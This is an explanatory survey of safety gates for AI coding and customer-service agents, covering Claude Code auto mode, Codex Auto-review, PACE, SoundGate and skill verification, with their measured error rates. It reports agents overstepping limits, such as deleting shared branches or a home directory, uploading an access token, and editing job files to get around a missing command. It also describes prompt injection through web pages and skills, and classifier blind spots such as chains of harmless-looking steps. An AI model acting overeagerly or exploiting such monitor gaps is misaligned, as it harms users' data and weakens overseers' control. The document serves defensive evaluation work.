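Parallel branches can keep reading and computing while SoundGate holds an action. In the email example, the email will go out during the pause unless it also goes through SoundGate and is marked as needing approval.

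The programmer has to choose the keys carefully. With the key "refund:8841", SoundGate would refuse the second of two legitimate $20 refunds on order 8841 as a duplicate. If the key changes every time the framework repeats a step, SoundGate can't detect the repetition.

In Khan's tests, SoundGate stopped every failure measured in the six frameworks and all 215 live failures. It also released all 20 legitimate changes in 20 customer-service runs, adding a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each. That is a small sample, and Khan designed both the tests and the program.

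The measurements of the frameworks hold for the versions tested, but the claims for SoundGate hold only if every tool is routed through it (complete mediation). If programmers merely agree to do this, a forgotten tool will act without anyone noticing. Khan therefore also used the operating system to block tools from every network address except SoundGate's. A forgotten tool then fails with an error when it tries to use the network, which somebody will probably notice. Actions through shared files or memory need similar restrictions.

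The mathematical proofs cover only a model of SoundGate's decision logic, not the running program. Khan tested the program against the model, and both gave the same answers on 12 million random operations. This is strong evidence that they match, but not a proof, and it doesn't cover the network or the operating system. The wider verification work did find two bugs that earlier tests had missed. It doesn't show whether a person was right to approve an action, and SoundGate can't recall a payment after releasing it.

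### Attempts and effects

When a gate rejects a request, the agent has attempted something forbidden, but nothing has happened outside. Ferrando separates the history of attempts from the history of what actually happened, because confusing them can make a gate useless. A fail-stop monitor checks whether the agent has ever attempted a violation. After one forbidden attempt, it keeps reporting a violation, so a gate that blocks whenever it does so will block every later request. A recoverable gate checks only whether the current request is allowed, given what has actually happened.

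Suppose the customer paid $40 for order 8841 and the agent makes three calls:

| Call | Fail-stop monitor | Recoverable gate |
|---|---|---|
| Refund $8,841 | Rejects, because the customer paid only $40 | Rejects, because the customer paid only $40 |
| Refund $40 | Rejects, because of the earlier attempt | Allows |
| Refund $40 again | Rejects, because of the earlier attempt | Rejects, because nothing is left to refund |

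The fail-stop monitor and the recoverable gate both prevent the wrong payments, but only the recoverable gate lets the customer receive the $40. Clearing the monitor's memory after each rejection wouldn't be a safe fix. If that memory held the total refunded, the third rejection would erase the record of the $40, and a fourth call could pay it again.

A fail-stop monitor makes sense if the company wants to abandon a task at the first violation. This can greatly reduce how many tasks agents complete. In the VeriGuard tests, they completed none when any violation ended the task. A company can also use both a monitor to record every forbidden attempt for later review and a recoverable gate to control which actions run.

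Ferrando tested a recoverable design on seven scripted sequences containing six unsafe and 28 safe requests. One monitor checked approvals and timing, and the other checked the content and destination of reports. Each monitor alone let two unsafe requests through. Together they blocked all six and allowed all the safe ones, including reports sent after an earlier rejection. Ferrando wrote the sequences, so the test shows that the design works but not how often it would err in real use.

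### When the gate itself fails

Like any program, a gate can crash or become unreachable. While the fault lasts, if the gate fails open, actions run without a decision, so it is no longer sound. If it fails closed, no actions run, so it is no longer transparent.

Reddy and colleagues made the airline gates fail open so that bugs in the gates wouldn't cause new false blocks. That is reasonable in a benchmark, where no real customer loses a booking. But failing open helps only with bugs that raise an error, not with a bad rule like the baggage gate's.

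SoundGate fails closed because Khan intends it for irreversible actions, and failing open would leave them uncontrolled during every outage. When Khan killed the program during a session, the next request failed and the tool didn't act. After a restart, SoundGate used a log on disk to recognise an action it had already released and refused to release it again. If it finds damage in the middle of that log, it won't start until someone repairs it, because the damaged part may have recorded releases or cancellations. An action can wait forever if its approver never answers, so Khan tested an add-on that rejects it after a time limit.

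For refunds, failing closed seems clearly better to me. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 refund calls a month are wrong. If the gate crashes on ten calls a month at random, failing open on those calls would let through about one wrong refund every five months. Failing closed would delay about ten correct refunds a month, which staff could handle themselves. If unusual calls are more likely both to be wrong and to crash the gate, the case for failing closed is stronger. For a tool that only looks up an order's delivery date, the company could reasonably choose to fail open.

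## Model-based approval of agent actions

SoundGate can hold a payment until a person approves it, but that helps only if the person reads the request. Coding agents ask for permission so often that many people stop reading. Anthropic and OpenAI have each built a model-based gate, in which a second language model decides whether an action may run. Such a gate can also handle requests too vague for fixed code. If a programmer asks an agent to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work in a repository), no simple rule can determine which branches she meant. A model can make a sensible guess, but it will sometimes be wrong.

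### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people who answer the same question all day stop paying attention to it.

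A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that, because if 20 of 10,000 proposed actions are dangerous, a perfect reviewer still approves 99.8% of them. Users' other choices are better evidence. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them for approval, though some may just want a different plan. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts turned off. About half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets certain shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover every Python program, and a Python program can do almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of rule among a sizeable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI.

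Turning off approval prompts can lead to lost files. In July, OpenAI looked into reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux's explanation that this happened most often when Codex had full access without a sandbox or automatic review. The model would try to set up a temporary directory and delete the user's home directory by mistake.

### How Claude Code's auto mode works

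Anthropic keeps a log of its own agents' misbehaviour. In one incident, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared repository. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic calls such actions overeager, because the agent is trying to help but goes further than the user would approve. Auto mode mainly targets these actions and honest mistakes, such as deleting a shared resource that the agent mistook for a test copy.

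Each tool call goes through up to three tiers:

1. Tools that only read or search run at once, as do commands that the user's own rules allow. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one allowing every Python program, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the later tiers.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without a check. Anthropic's reasoning is that version control keeps the earlier versions, so people can review the edits afterwards.
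3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks the action. This tier includes shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere.

The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March, has two stages. In the first, the model answers yes or no in a single token, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage flags an action, the model gets the same input with a different last instruction, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. This reasoning is slow and expensive, but few actions need it, and the server can reuse most of its work from the first stage because only the last instruction changes.

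The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the results of its tools. Anthropic removes the prose so that the agent can't argue its way past the gate, for example by claiming that the user approved something implicitly. It removes the tool results because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. (A separate probe screens those results before the agent reads them.)

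Anthropic also tried giving the classifier other inputs. It did worse on overeager actions when the input included the prose and tool results. When given only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Under this design, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't check whether the agent took that ID from a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic therefore authorises only what the user has asked for, not what the agent chose itself, so the classifier should block the cancellation even if the agent picked the right job.

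An agent can also hand part of its work to a second agent, called a subagent. The subagent receives its instructions as a user message, so anything the first agent told it to do looks as if the user authorised it. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and checks the subagent's actions again before the subagent returns its results.

The rules themselves are ordinary English sentences that the model interprets. Anthropic's October documentation sorts them into four levels:

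1. Hard blocks apply whatever the user says. The built-in one covers sending private data outside.
2. Soft blocks cover other destructive actions, such as a force-push, which overwrites a repository's shared history.
3. Exceptions cancel matching soft blocks.
4. A user's explicit request also cancels a soft block. "Force-push this branch" counts as explicit, but "clean up the repo" doesn't.

Companies can add their own rules and list the servers and storage they trust. The classifier ignores such settings when they come from a project's files, since otherwise anyone able to change the repository could write exceptions for the agent. For actions that must never run, Anthropic recommends separate deny rules, which fixed code applies before the call reaches the classifier.

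### How Codex's Auto-review works

Codex relies on its sandbox first, and nobody reviews what the agent does inside it. The agent must ask for approval to reach a blocked website or write outside the permitted folders. With Auto-review turned on, a second Codex agent reviews the request instead of a person. Trębacz and colleagues prefer a separate reviewer because the main agent's job is to finish the task, which creates pressure to treat approval as an obstacle.

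The reviewer gets more information than Claude Code's classifier. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, it typically receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls with their outputs, and the exact action. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run read-only checks, which could show it whose job abc123 is, though it rarely runs them. But the extra input can also expose it to planted text in a tool output or a persuasive message from the agent. Anthropic's tests favoured the narrower input, but they used a different model and different rules, so the result may not carry over to Codex.

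Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative count from use inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

The sandbox settings therefore matter as much as the reviewer, because they determine which actions it reviews. If too many routine actions need review, OpenAI advises users to let the agent write to a specific extra folder or run a specific command rather than make the reviewer more lenient.

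### What the two companies measured

Anthropic tested auto mode in March on three sets of data:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions allowed (52 real cases) | Data leaks allowed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false positives but lets a larger number of dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for ordinary use because it comes from 52 cases that really happened. It is also imprecise, since about 9 misses in 52 cases gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%.

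In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) hasn't mentioned a force-push. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox and denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. The approval rate doesn't measure accuracy, because Trębacz and colleagues calculated it on requests that users had already approved, and some users approve without reading. If the reviewer correctly denied a dangerous command that a tired user had approved, the rate would fall.

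The two companies' rates aren't directly comparable either. Anthropic's 0.4% is a share of harmless tool calls, while OpenAI's 0.9% denial rate is a share of requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's denials make up only 0.07% of all actions. OpenAI also used synthetic data to help write its overeager cases, whereas Anthropic's came from real sessions.

### Three false alarms in every four or five blocks

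Suppose 20 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. This number is an assumption, since neither company reports how common dangerous actions are. Anthropic's March rates then give roughly these results:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 17 | 40 | 57 |
| Allowed | 3 | 9,940 | 9,943 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The classifier blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions, but dangerous actions are so rare that only about three in ten blocks are correct. A user who sees mostly mistaken blocks may start overriding all of them, which would bring back approval fatigue in another form.

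The first stage alone would catch about 19 dangerous actions but raise about 850 false alarms. Adding the second stage removes about 810 of those false alarms but misses two more dangerous actions. That seems a good trade for most programming work, but it is a bad one if a single miss could destroy a company's only copy of its data.

### Comparing auto mode with people

A classifier that misses 17% of overeager actions could still be better than the people it replaces. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what looked like an ordinary coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode:

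| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89%. Combining the two would have raised the total only to 89.6%, because the testers caught just 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. The testers also became less attentive, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

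This is strong evidence that people who click through prompts catch very little. It is weaker evidence about programmers protecting their own work, because the testers worked in a test environment where they had nothing to lose. The commands were also clearly dangerous, while the hard cases for a classifier are those where the user's intent is unclear. Anthropic reports no false positive rate for this study, so it doesn't show how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked to reach 89%.

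Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged for review. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also leave out harm in unflagged sessions.

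In a third test, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, the improved classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, which supports Anthropic's claim that the improvement extends to new attacks.

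Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers in August. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that, from version 2.1.283, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode on every plan, and in late October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. Some rules have also become looser. In March, the default rules blocked pushing changes directly to a repository's main branch. By October they allowed it for the repository in use, and a team that wants a person to check first has to add a rule. A new version of auto-review came out around the start of August. The published error rates therefore describe earlier versions of both auto mode and auto-review.

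Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The testers' attention faded quickly, so such a review will probably work better if the reviewer has seen few other prompts beforehand, though the study didn't test this.

### An outside test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on requests with a clear purpose but unclear scope. They wrote 128 prompts for four kinds of task: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a cluster, restarting faulty services and deleting stored files. The prompts varied in how specific they were, how many items they could refer to and whether the target was a live system. For instance, one prompt names the job to cancel, while in another the user says only that "my stale job for ticket 4812 could use attention".

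Each prompt came with a fixed list of the items that the agent was allowed to change. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the tasks in isolated containers with imitation command-line tools, and Claude Opus judged whether each action stayed within the list. A human checker agreed with Opus on 44 of 50 sampled actions. The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something:

| | Unsafe, blocked | Unsafe, allowed | Safe, blocked | Safe, allowed | False negative rate | False positive rate |
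|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| The 160 that reached the classifier | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| The 93 file edits in the project | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |

Auto mode only slightly raised the share of whole tasks that the agent completed safely, from 29.7% with no permission checks to 32.8%. The gain came from tasks that involved restarting services, where the rate rose from 43.8% to 59.4% because the classifier blocked unauthorised restarts of live systems. The rate fell slightly for tasks that involved deleting stored files.

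### Why one test found 17% and the other 81%

Anthropic's 17% comes from the 52 selected actions, although Ji and colleagues describe it as a result on production traffic. Both tests are small, and they differ in at least four ways.

Coverage is the easiest difference to measure. In Ji and colleagues' test, 93 of the 253 actions were file edits inside the project folder, which auto mode lets through in its second tier. When the agent couldn't find the command for cancelling a job, for example, it sometimes edited the file that listed the jobs instead. Without the 93 edits, the false negative rate is still 70.3%, so they account for only 11 of the 64 percentage points between the two results. Such edits also had unusually large effects in the benchmark because it kept its records in the project folder. But many real projects contain files that control live systems, and version control won't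 help if a change takes effect before anyone reviews it. Auto-review has a similar gap, because it doesn't check edits that the sandbox permits.

The choice of cases probably matters more. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side, with names like `job-dev-4812-a` and `job-dev-4812-s`. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused an action or someone flagged it later, so a person had noticed a problem in every case. A session in which an agent quietly cancelled a colleague's similarly named job might never have entered the collection.

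The two tests also differ in what counts as permission. Under Anthropic's rules, a vague remark isn't an instruction, and the agent shouldn't pick a target for the user. Ji and colleagues' list counts cancelling the right job as authorised even after a remark that the job "could use attention". If the classifier blocked that cancellation, it would be following Anthropic's rules, but the block would count as a false positive. This could explain part of the 31.9%.

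Finally, the classifier lacked facts it needed. It could not tell that a job belonged to someone else, because that information was in the job list, a tool output it did not see. It seems to have judged actions partly by how sweeping they looked. It missed 94.4% of unsafe actions when the request named a single target and 77.6% when the request covered a wide range, although Ji and colleagues warn that part of this trend comes from the mix of tasks.

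Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, had warned that the classifier might allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous. The stress test suggests that it usually does so for some kinds of work, at least in the April version. The test included no human reviewers, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better.

A company can't apply either set of rates to its own agents. More than half of the actions in the stress test were unsafe, so 27 of the classifier's 49 blocks (55%) were correct. If the classifier had the same error rates on 10,000 actions of which 20 were dangerous, it would block about 6 dangerous actions and nearly 3,200 harmless ones. To find out which rates apply, a company has to label a sample of its own agents' actions, including some that the gate allowed.

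### What happens after a block

When auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code gives the agent the reason in place of a tool result and tells it to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. Codex does much the same. A false positive then usually leads to one more attempt rather than a failed task. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of its denials. That is far above the 5.5% to 9.1% in the LEANGUARD tests, but OpenAI also counts cases where the agent found another way, and those tests didn't.

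Both products limit how often the agent can try:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Denials in a row | 3 | 3 |
| Denials in total | 20 in a session | 10 of the last 50 reviews in a turn |
| What happens then | The user approves actions manually, or the run ends if no user is present | Codex stops the turn |

The limits matter because each attempt gives the classifier another chance to miss a dangerous action. If each attempt had a 17% chance of getting through, Ray's formula for independent misses gives an agent a 43% chance of succeeding within three attempts and a 98% chance within twenty. The true figures may be lower because the classifier will often give similar answers to similar calls. The limit on total denials covers agents whose blocked attempts are mixed with allowed actions, since each allowed action resets the count of consecutive denials.

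Harmless work should rarely reach these limits. With a false positive rate of 0.4%, an agent would make about 5,000 harmless calls before 20 were wrongly blocked. If the errors are independent, the chance that three harmless calls in a row are wrongly blocked is about 1 in 16 million. At the stress test's rate of 31.9%, that chance is about 3%, so an agent doing ambiguous work on live systems could stop fairly often for no good reason.

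Users can overrule a denial. In Codex, the user's approval covers one retry of exactly the same action. The retry still goes to the reviewer, which can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of block. In Claude Code, the user can mark a blocked action for another attempt or state the intention explicitly in the next message. If the classifier fails to return a usable answer, Claude Code denies the action, according to Anthropic's documentation.

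### Harm spread over several steps

A gate that checks each action separately can miss harm that builds up across actions. Suppose an agent is freeing disk space and deletes old backups one by one. Each deletion looks routine, but after the thirtieth there are no backups left to restore from. Chen's ten $50 coupons added up in the same way, and the remedy there was a running total.

Claude Code's classifier is partly protected against this because it receives the earlier tool calls as well as the current one. It treats chained commands as a single action, and if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier judges what the script does. But it still has to recognise the pattern, and it doesn't receive the results that would show how many backups remain.

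OpenAI tested the reviewer on whole runs from the hard version of the MonitoringBench benchmark. Trębacz and colleagues counted a run as caught if the reviewer would have rejected at least one of its actions, and the reviewer caught 96.1% of runs. One rejection prevents the harm if the harm needs every step, but not if the damage happened before the rejected step. The test also doesn't help with runs in which no single step looks wrong.

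According to Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, Anthropic's position is that a classifier can't be expected to catch determined chains of individually harmless steps. Trębacz and colleagues similarly warn that Auto-review doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions, since the model's requests may look innocent. Testers have also misled such gates into approving commands that should have been blocked.

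Both companies therefore recommend keeping other controls around the model. If the sandbox has no access to the backups, the agent cannot delete them, however harmless each step looks. A fixed rule can also require the agent to leave at least three backups. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI combines the sandbox and network limits described earlier with fixed rules for particular commands. Its administrators set the most important limits centrally, so neither the agent nor the user can change them.

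## Trust in tool outputs and reusable skills

Sandboxes and gates limit what an agent does, but the agent bases its actions partly on what its tools return. A tool's output can be wrong, like the "success" that the refund tool returned after paying out $8,841. It can be stale, for example if the tool reads a copy of an order record made before the last refund. It can also contain a prompt injection. A gate may not catch these problems, because a call based on bad output can look normal.

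Engineers use three kinds of mark to show how far an agent or a gate should rely on tool outputs and reusable skills. An origin label records where a value came from. A suspicion score is a classifier's estimate of how much a text looks like an attack. A verification level records which checks a component, such as a skill, has passed. A skill is a reusable package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. These marks help mainly against attacks and badly behaved components, and they don't show whether a value such as an exchange rate or a delivery date is correct.

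### Following a value from a web page to a payment

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, describe a gate that tracks the origin of the values in a tool call. Suppose an employee asks an agent to pay a supplier's $40 invoice, and the agent gets the account number from a web page that an attacker has altered. PACE would handle it roughly like this:

1. The web tool returns the account number, 7731, as a separate field. PACE gives the value an identifier and labels it untrusted, as it does with anything from a web page, a tool, a stored memory or a skill.
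2. The model proposes `pay(account=7731, amount=40)`. PACE saves a fixed copy of the call and compares each argument with the values it already knows. The account number matches the one from the web page, so it keeps the untrusted label. The amount comes from the employee's request.
3. PACE adds the call to a graph, with one link from the account number to the payment and another from the payment to its effect, money leaving the company. The company has marked this effect as unsafe.
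4. The graph now contains a path from an untrusted value to an unsafe effect. PACE looks for the cheapest permitted way to cut it, either by removing the argument or by blocking the call. Removing an argument is rarely permitted, so it nearly always blocks the call.

If the employee had typed 7731 in the request, the graph would contain no such path, and the same call would pass this check.

A second check tests whether the employee's request authorises the payment. PACE turns the request into a set of permissions with limits on purpose, arguments and budget, and text from the model or a web page can't add to them. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, this check can override the first, so PACE restores the blocked call if the permissions cover a payment to account 7731. The mathematical guarantee that no untrusted value reaches an unsafe effect no longer holds for a restored call.

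The tracking can also miss where a value came from. If the model copies an account number out of a long paragraph, or reassembles it from pieces, PACE may treat it as a new value with no link to the web page, which leaves only the permission check to stop the payment.

### What origin labels add

Li and colleagues tested PACE with three models on eight benchmarks. These are the AgentDojo results, with the most successful group of attacks for each model:

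| Model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with PACE | Tasks completed, without → with PACE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 48.0% → 0.0% | 62.6% → 59.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99.8% → 5.1% | 75.7% → 75.3% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 100.0% → 8.1% | 73.8% → 72.1% |

PACE had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for it, in 76 of 79 comparisons with other defences. It did much worse on one group of InjecAgent attacks, where 31% still succeeded against gpt-5.6-luna. An automated search for new attacks on 30 AgentDojo cases found successful attacks in 21 cases without a defence and in none with PACE. With only 30 cases, the true success rate with PACE could still be as high as about 11%, and the search covered only one model.

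To find out which part did the work, the researchers ran 1,167 cases on the Qwen model with different parts turned off:

| Benchmark | Measure | No defence | Origin check only | Permission check only | Full PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Attacks that succeeded | 37.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo | Tasks completed | 76.8% | 13.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| AgentDyn | Attacks that succeeded | 25.0% | 0.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
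| AgentDyn | Tasks completed | 66.7% | 0.0% | 36.7% | 33.3% |
| PASB | Attacks that succeeded | 41.4% | 31.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PASB | Tasks completed | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The origin check alone stops many attacks, but it also stops most of the agent's work. On AgentDyn it proposed a cut in 5,842 of the 6,647 call records, or 88%, as expected when people use agents to act on what they find. The permission check alone stopped nearly all the attacks and let the agent do much more. Blocking on origin alone therefore looks impractical for an agent that works with outside information. The experiment doesn't show that origin labels are useless, though, because the permission check can also use provenance. NOMOS takes the opposite approach and accepts tool results as facts, which works only if the tools are right.

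How much PACE lowers task performance also depends on the tasks. On the full benchmarks, performance on ordinary tasks fell by at most three percentage points, but in this smaller set the full system halved the share of AgentDyn tasks completed.

### A probe that warns the agent

Claude Code's auto mode has a separate defence for what the agent reads. According to Anthropic, a probe scans each file, web page, command output and outside tool response before it reaches the agent. If the text looks like an attempt to take over the agent, such as a line on a web page telling it to download and run a script, the probe leaves the text in place and adds a warning to treat it as suspect and go back to what the user asked for. Similarly, if the final check on a subagent's work finds a problem, the main agent still gets the results, with a warning in front.

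False alarms do little harm if the probe only issues a warning. If a programmer asks for a summary of an article about prompt injection, the probe may well flag the examples in it, but the agent can still summarise them. If the probe deleted suspicious text instead, the summary would lack the most important passages.

However, the agent can ignore a warning, as it sometimes ignored explanations in the VeriGuard tests. Auto mode therefore relies on its action classifier, which doesn't receive tool results, as a second defence. To succeed, an attack has to mislead the agent despite the probe and then produce an action that the classifier considers safe and in line with the user's request.

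This is a sensible design, but Anthropic reports no error rates for the probe itself. Outsiders can't tell how often it misses an attack, or how often the agent obeys planted text despite a warning.

### The Trajectory Labs comparison

In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested how well Claude Code and Codex resist prompt injection. Anthropic commissioned the comparison and published the results, but had no access to the 72 attack scenarios. Trajectory Labs ran each scenario ten times. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as leaked data or financial fraud.

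| Models and product | Attacks that succeeded with the gate | Attacks that succeeded without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The absence of successful attacks with auto mode is weak evidence that it helps, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. If each of the three models faced all 720 attempts, the 0.09% success rate without auto mode is about 2 successful attacks in 2,160. The probe and the classifier could have prevented only those two or so, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Trajectory Labs also tested the two together, so the results don't show what either contributes.

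A better test of the gate would use attacks that often succeed without it. Trajectory Labs optimised its attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models compared. Attacks optimised against the newer models and their gate might succeed more often. Repeating one scenario ten times also provides less evidence than testing ten different scenarios. If we count only the 72 scenarios, zero successful attacks is compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

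The Codex figures are better evidence that a product's safeguards can matter, since the success rate fell by more than two thirds. But Codex's full-access mode removes the sandbox as well as the reviewer, so the reviewer may account for only part of the drop. Comparing the two companies also requires some caution, because Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection for both products, which left out safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions, and because the test predates the newer version of Auto-review.

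### Verification levels for skills

A skill needs a different kind of assessment from a web page, because an agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions. A malicious skill can therefore influence every later step of a run. Companies often sign software packages, but a signature on a skill shows only who approved it, not what it will make an agent do. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, argues that a program should treat every skill as untrusted until someone has verified it.

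Asking a person before every irreversible action would lead to approval fatigue, so Metere gives each skill a level that determines when the program asks. The level is part of the skill's manifest, a signed file that also lists the actions the skill may take:

| Level | What it requires | When a person is asked about an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | Every time |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within the listed actions | Only for actions outside the list |
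| Tested | The skill has also passed a test with hostile agents | As for declared, but the session ends if the log doesn't match what changed |
| Formal | A program has also checked a proof that the skill stays within the list | As for tested |

Suppose a company installs a refund skill whose manifest lists only payments. While the skill is unverified, a person has to approve every refund. Once the skill is declared, refunds go through without a prompt, but the program still asks before the agent sends an email, because the manifest doesn't list email. In another passage of the paper, the program refuses unlisted actions outright. Reversible actions need no approval at any trust level, because the program can undo them.

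The number of prompts falls when a skill moves from unverified to declared, a step that depends entirely on the signer's judgement. Testing and proof add assurance but don't reduce the prompts further. Metere describes the formal level as an aspiration for now.

A skill's trust level is fixed before a session starts, so an agent can't raise it while using the skill. If someone edits the skill, it must be verified again.

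### What "tested" means

For the tested level, Metere proposes putting the skill through runs in which agents have instructions to delete and alter files. Afterwards, a program compares two lists: *D*, the changes that actually happened, and *S*, the actions that the log records as approved and carried out. The skill passes if

*D* = *S*,

where two entries match if they have the same operation and the same target.

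This comparison detects actions that bypassed the gate, invented log entries, actions that silently failed and actions on the wrong target. It doesn't compare amounts or contents, so if the agent refunds $8,841 instead of $40 on order 8841, the run still passes because both lists contain a refund on that order.

In 27,000 simulated runs, the comparison caught every planted fault and raised no false alarms, but each fault was a mismatch of exactly the kind that the comparison looks for. The gate in these runs also approved every request, so agents could alter and delete files and still pass if the log recorded it. Passing therefore shows that the log is accurate, not that the skill is harmless. Metere, whose company builds the reference implementation, acknowledges that the criterion isn't sufficient for safety. He reports no test of whether skills at higher levels cause less damage in use.

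Li and colleagues show why review before use can't always replace checks during a run. They describe two mail skills with identical code that sends whatever text the model writes. One skill's instructions give a fixed template, while the other's tell the model to copy a password into the message. A reviewer who examines only the code has to treat both skills alike. Li and colleagues prove that if a sound gate can't distinguish a safe version from a leaking one using the available evidence, it must keep its runtime check for both.

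Reading the instructions would expose this particular password theft, and Metere's signer is supposed to examine the whole skill. But an attacker can disguise an instruction, and a harmless skill can lead the agent to a poisoned web page. A company could reasonably use levels to decide how often to ask a person, as long as it keeps the automatic checks. For example, a refund skill should not be able to refund more than the customer paid, even at the highest level.

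### Numeric trust scores for agents

Metere uses a few fixed levels instead of a continuous score because people can audit and revoke a discrete decision. He worries that an agent could persuade its way to a higher score on a continuous scale. By contrast, the AgentMesh component of Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit gives each agent a trust score from 0 to 1,000, which companies can use to decide what the agent may do. Microsoft announced the toolkit in April in *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026).

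The rules depend on which document one reads. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Identity and Trust* (2026) is a draft specification from May, and Microsoft's *Trust Score Calibration Guide* advises companies on using the score:

| | Draft specification | Calibration guide |
|---|---|---|
| Starting score | 500 | 600 for a registered agent with a verified human sponsor, 450 without a sponsor |
| Inputs and weights | Policy compliance 25%, security 25%, output quality 20%, resource efficiency 15%, collaboration with other agents 15% | Policy compliance 35%, task success 25%, absence of anomalies 25%, valid identity 15% |
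| Update | Each input moves a tenth of the way towards the latest signal | Fixed penalties, such as 50 points off the compliance input for a violation |
| Decay | 2 points an hour since the last good signal, but not below 100 | 2 points a day after seven idle days, with a floor that depends on the agent's tier |

After thirty days of inactivity, an agent with a score of 750 would decay to 100 (untrusted) under the specification's default settings, but only to 704 (still trusted) under the guide. Other pages describe score updates differently. The package page for AgentMesh shows a completed task adding 18 points in fixed steps, while Microsoft's tutorial for the TypeScript version describes the scoring as Bayesian.

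When an agent causes a problem, the specification also deducts points from agents that have worked with it, up to two steps away in the network. This could limit the damage if an attack has spread between them, but it penalises agents that did nothing wrong.

The specification's update rule for each input is an exponential moving average:

new value = 0.9 × old value + 0.1 × signal.

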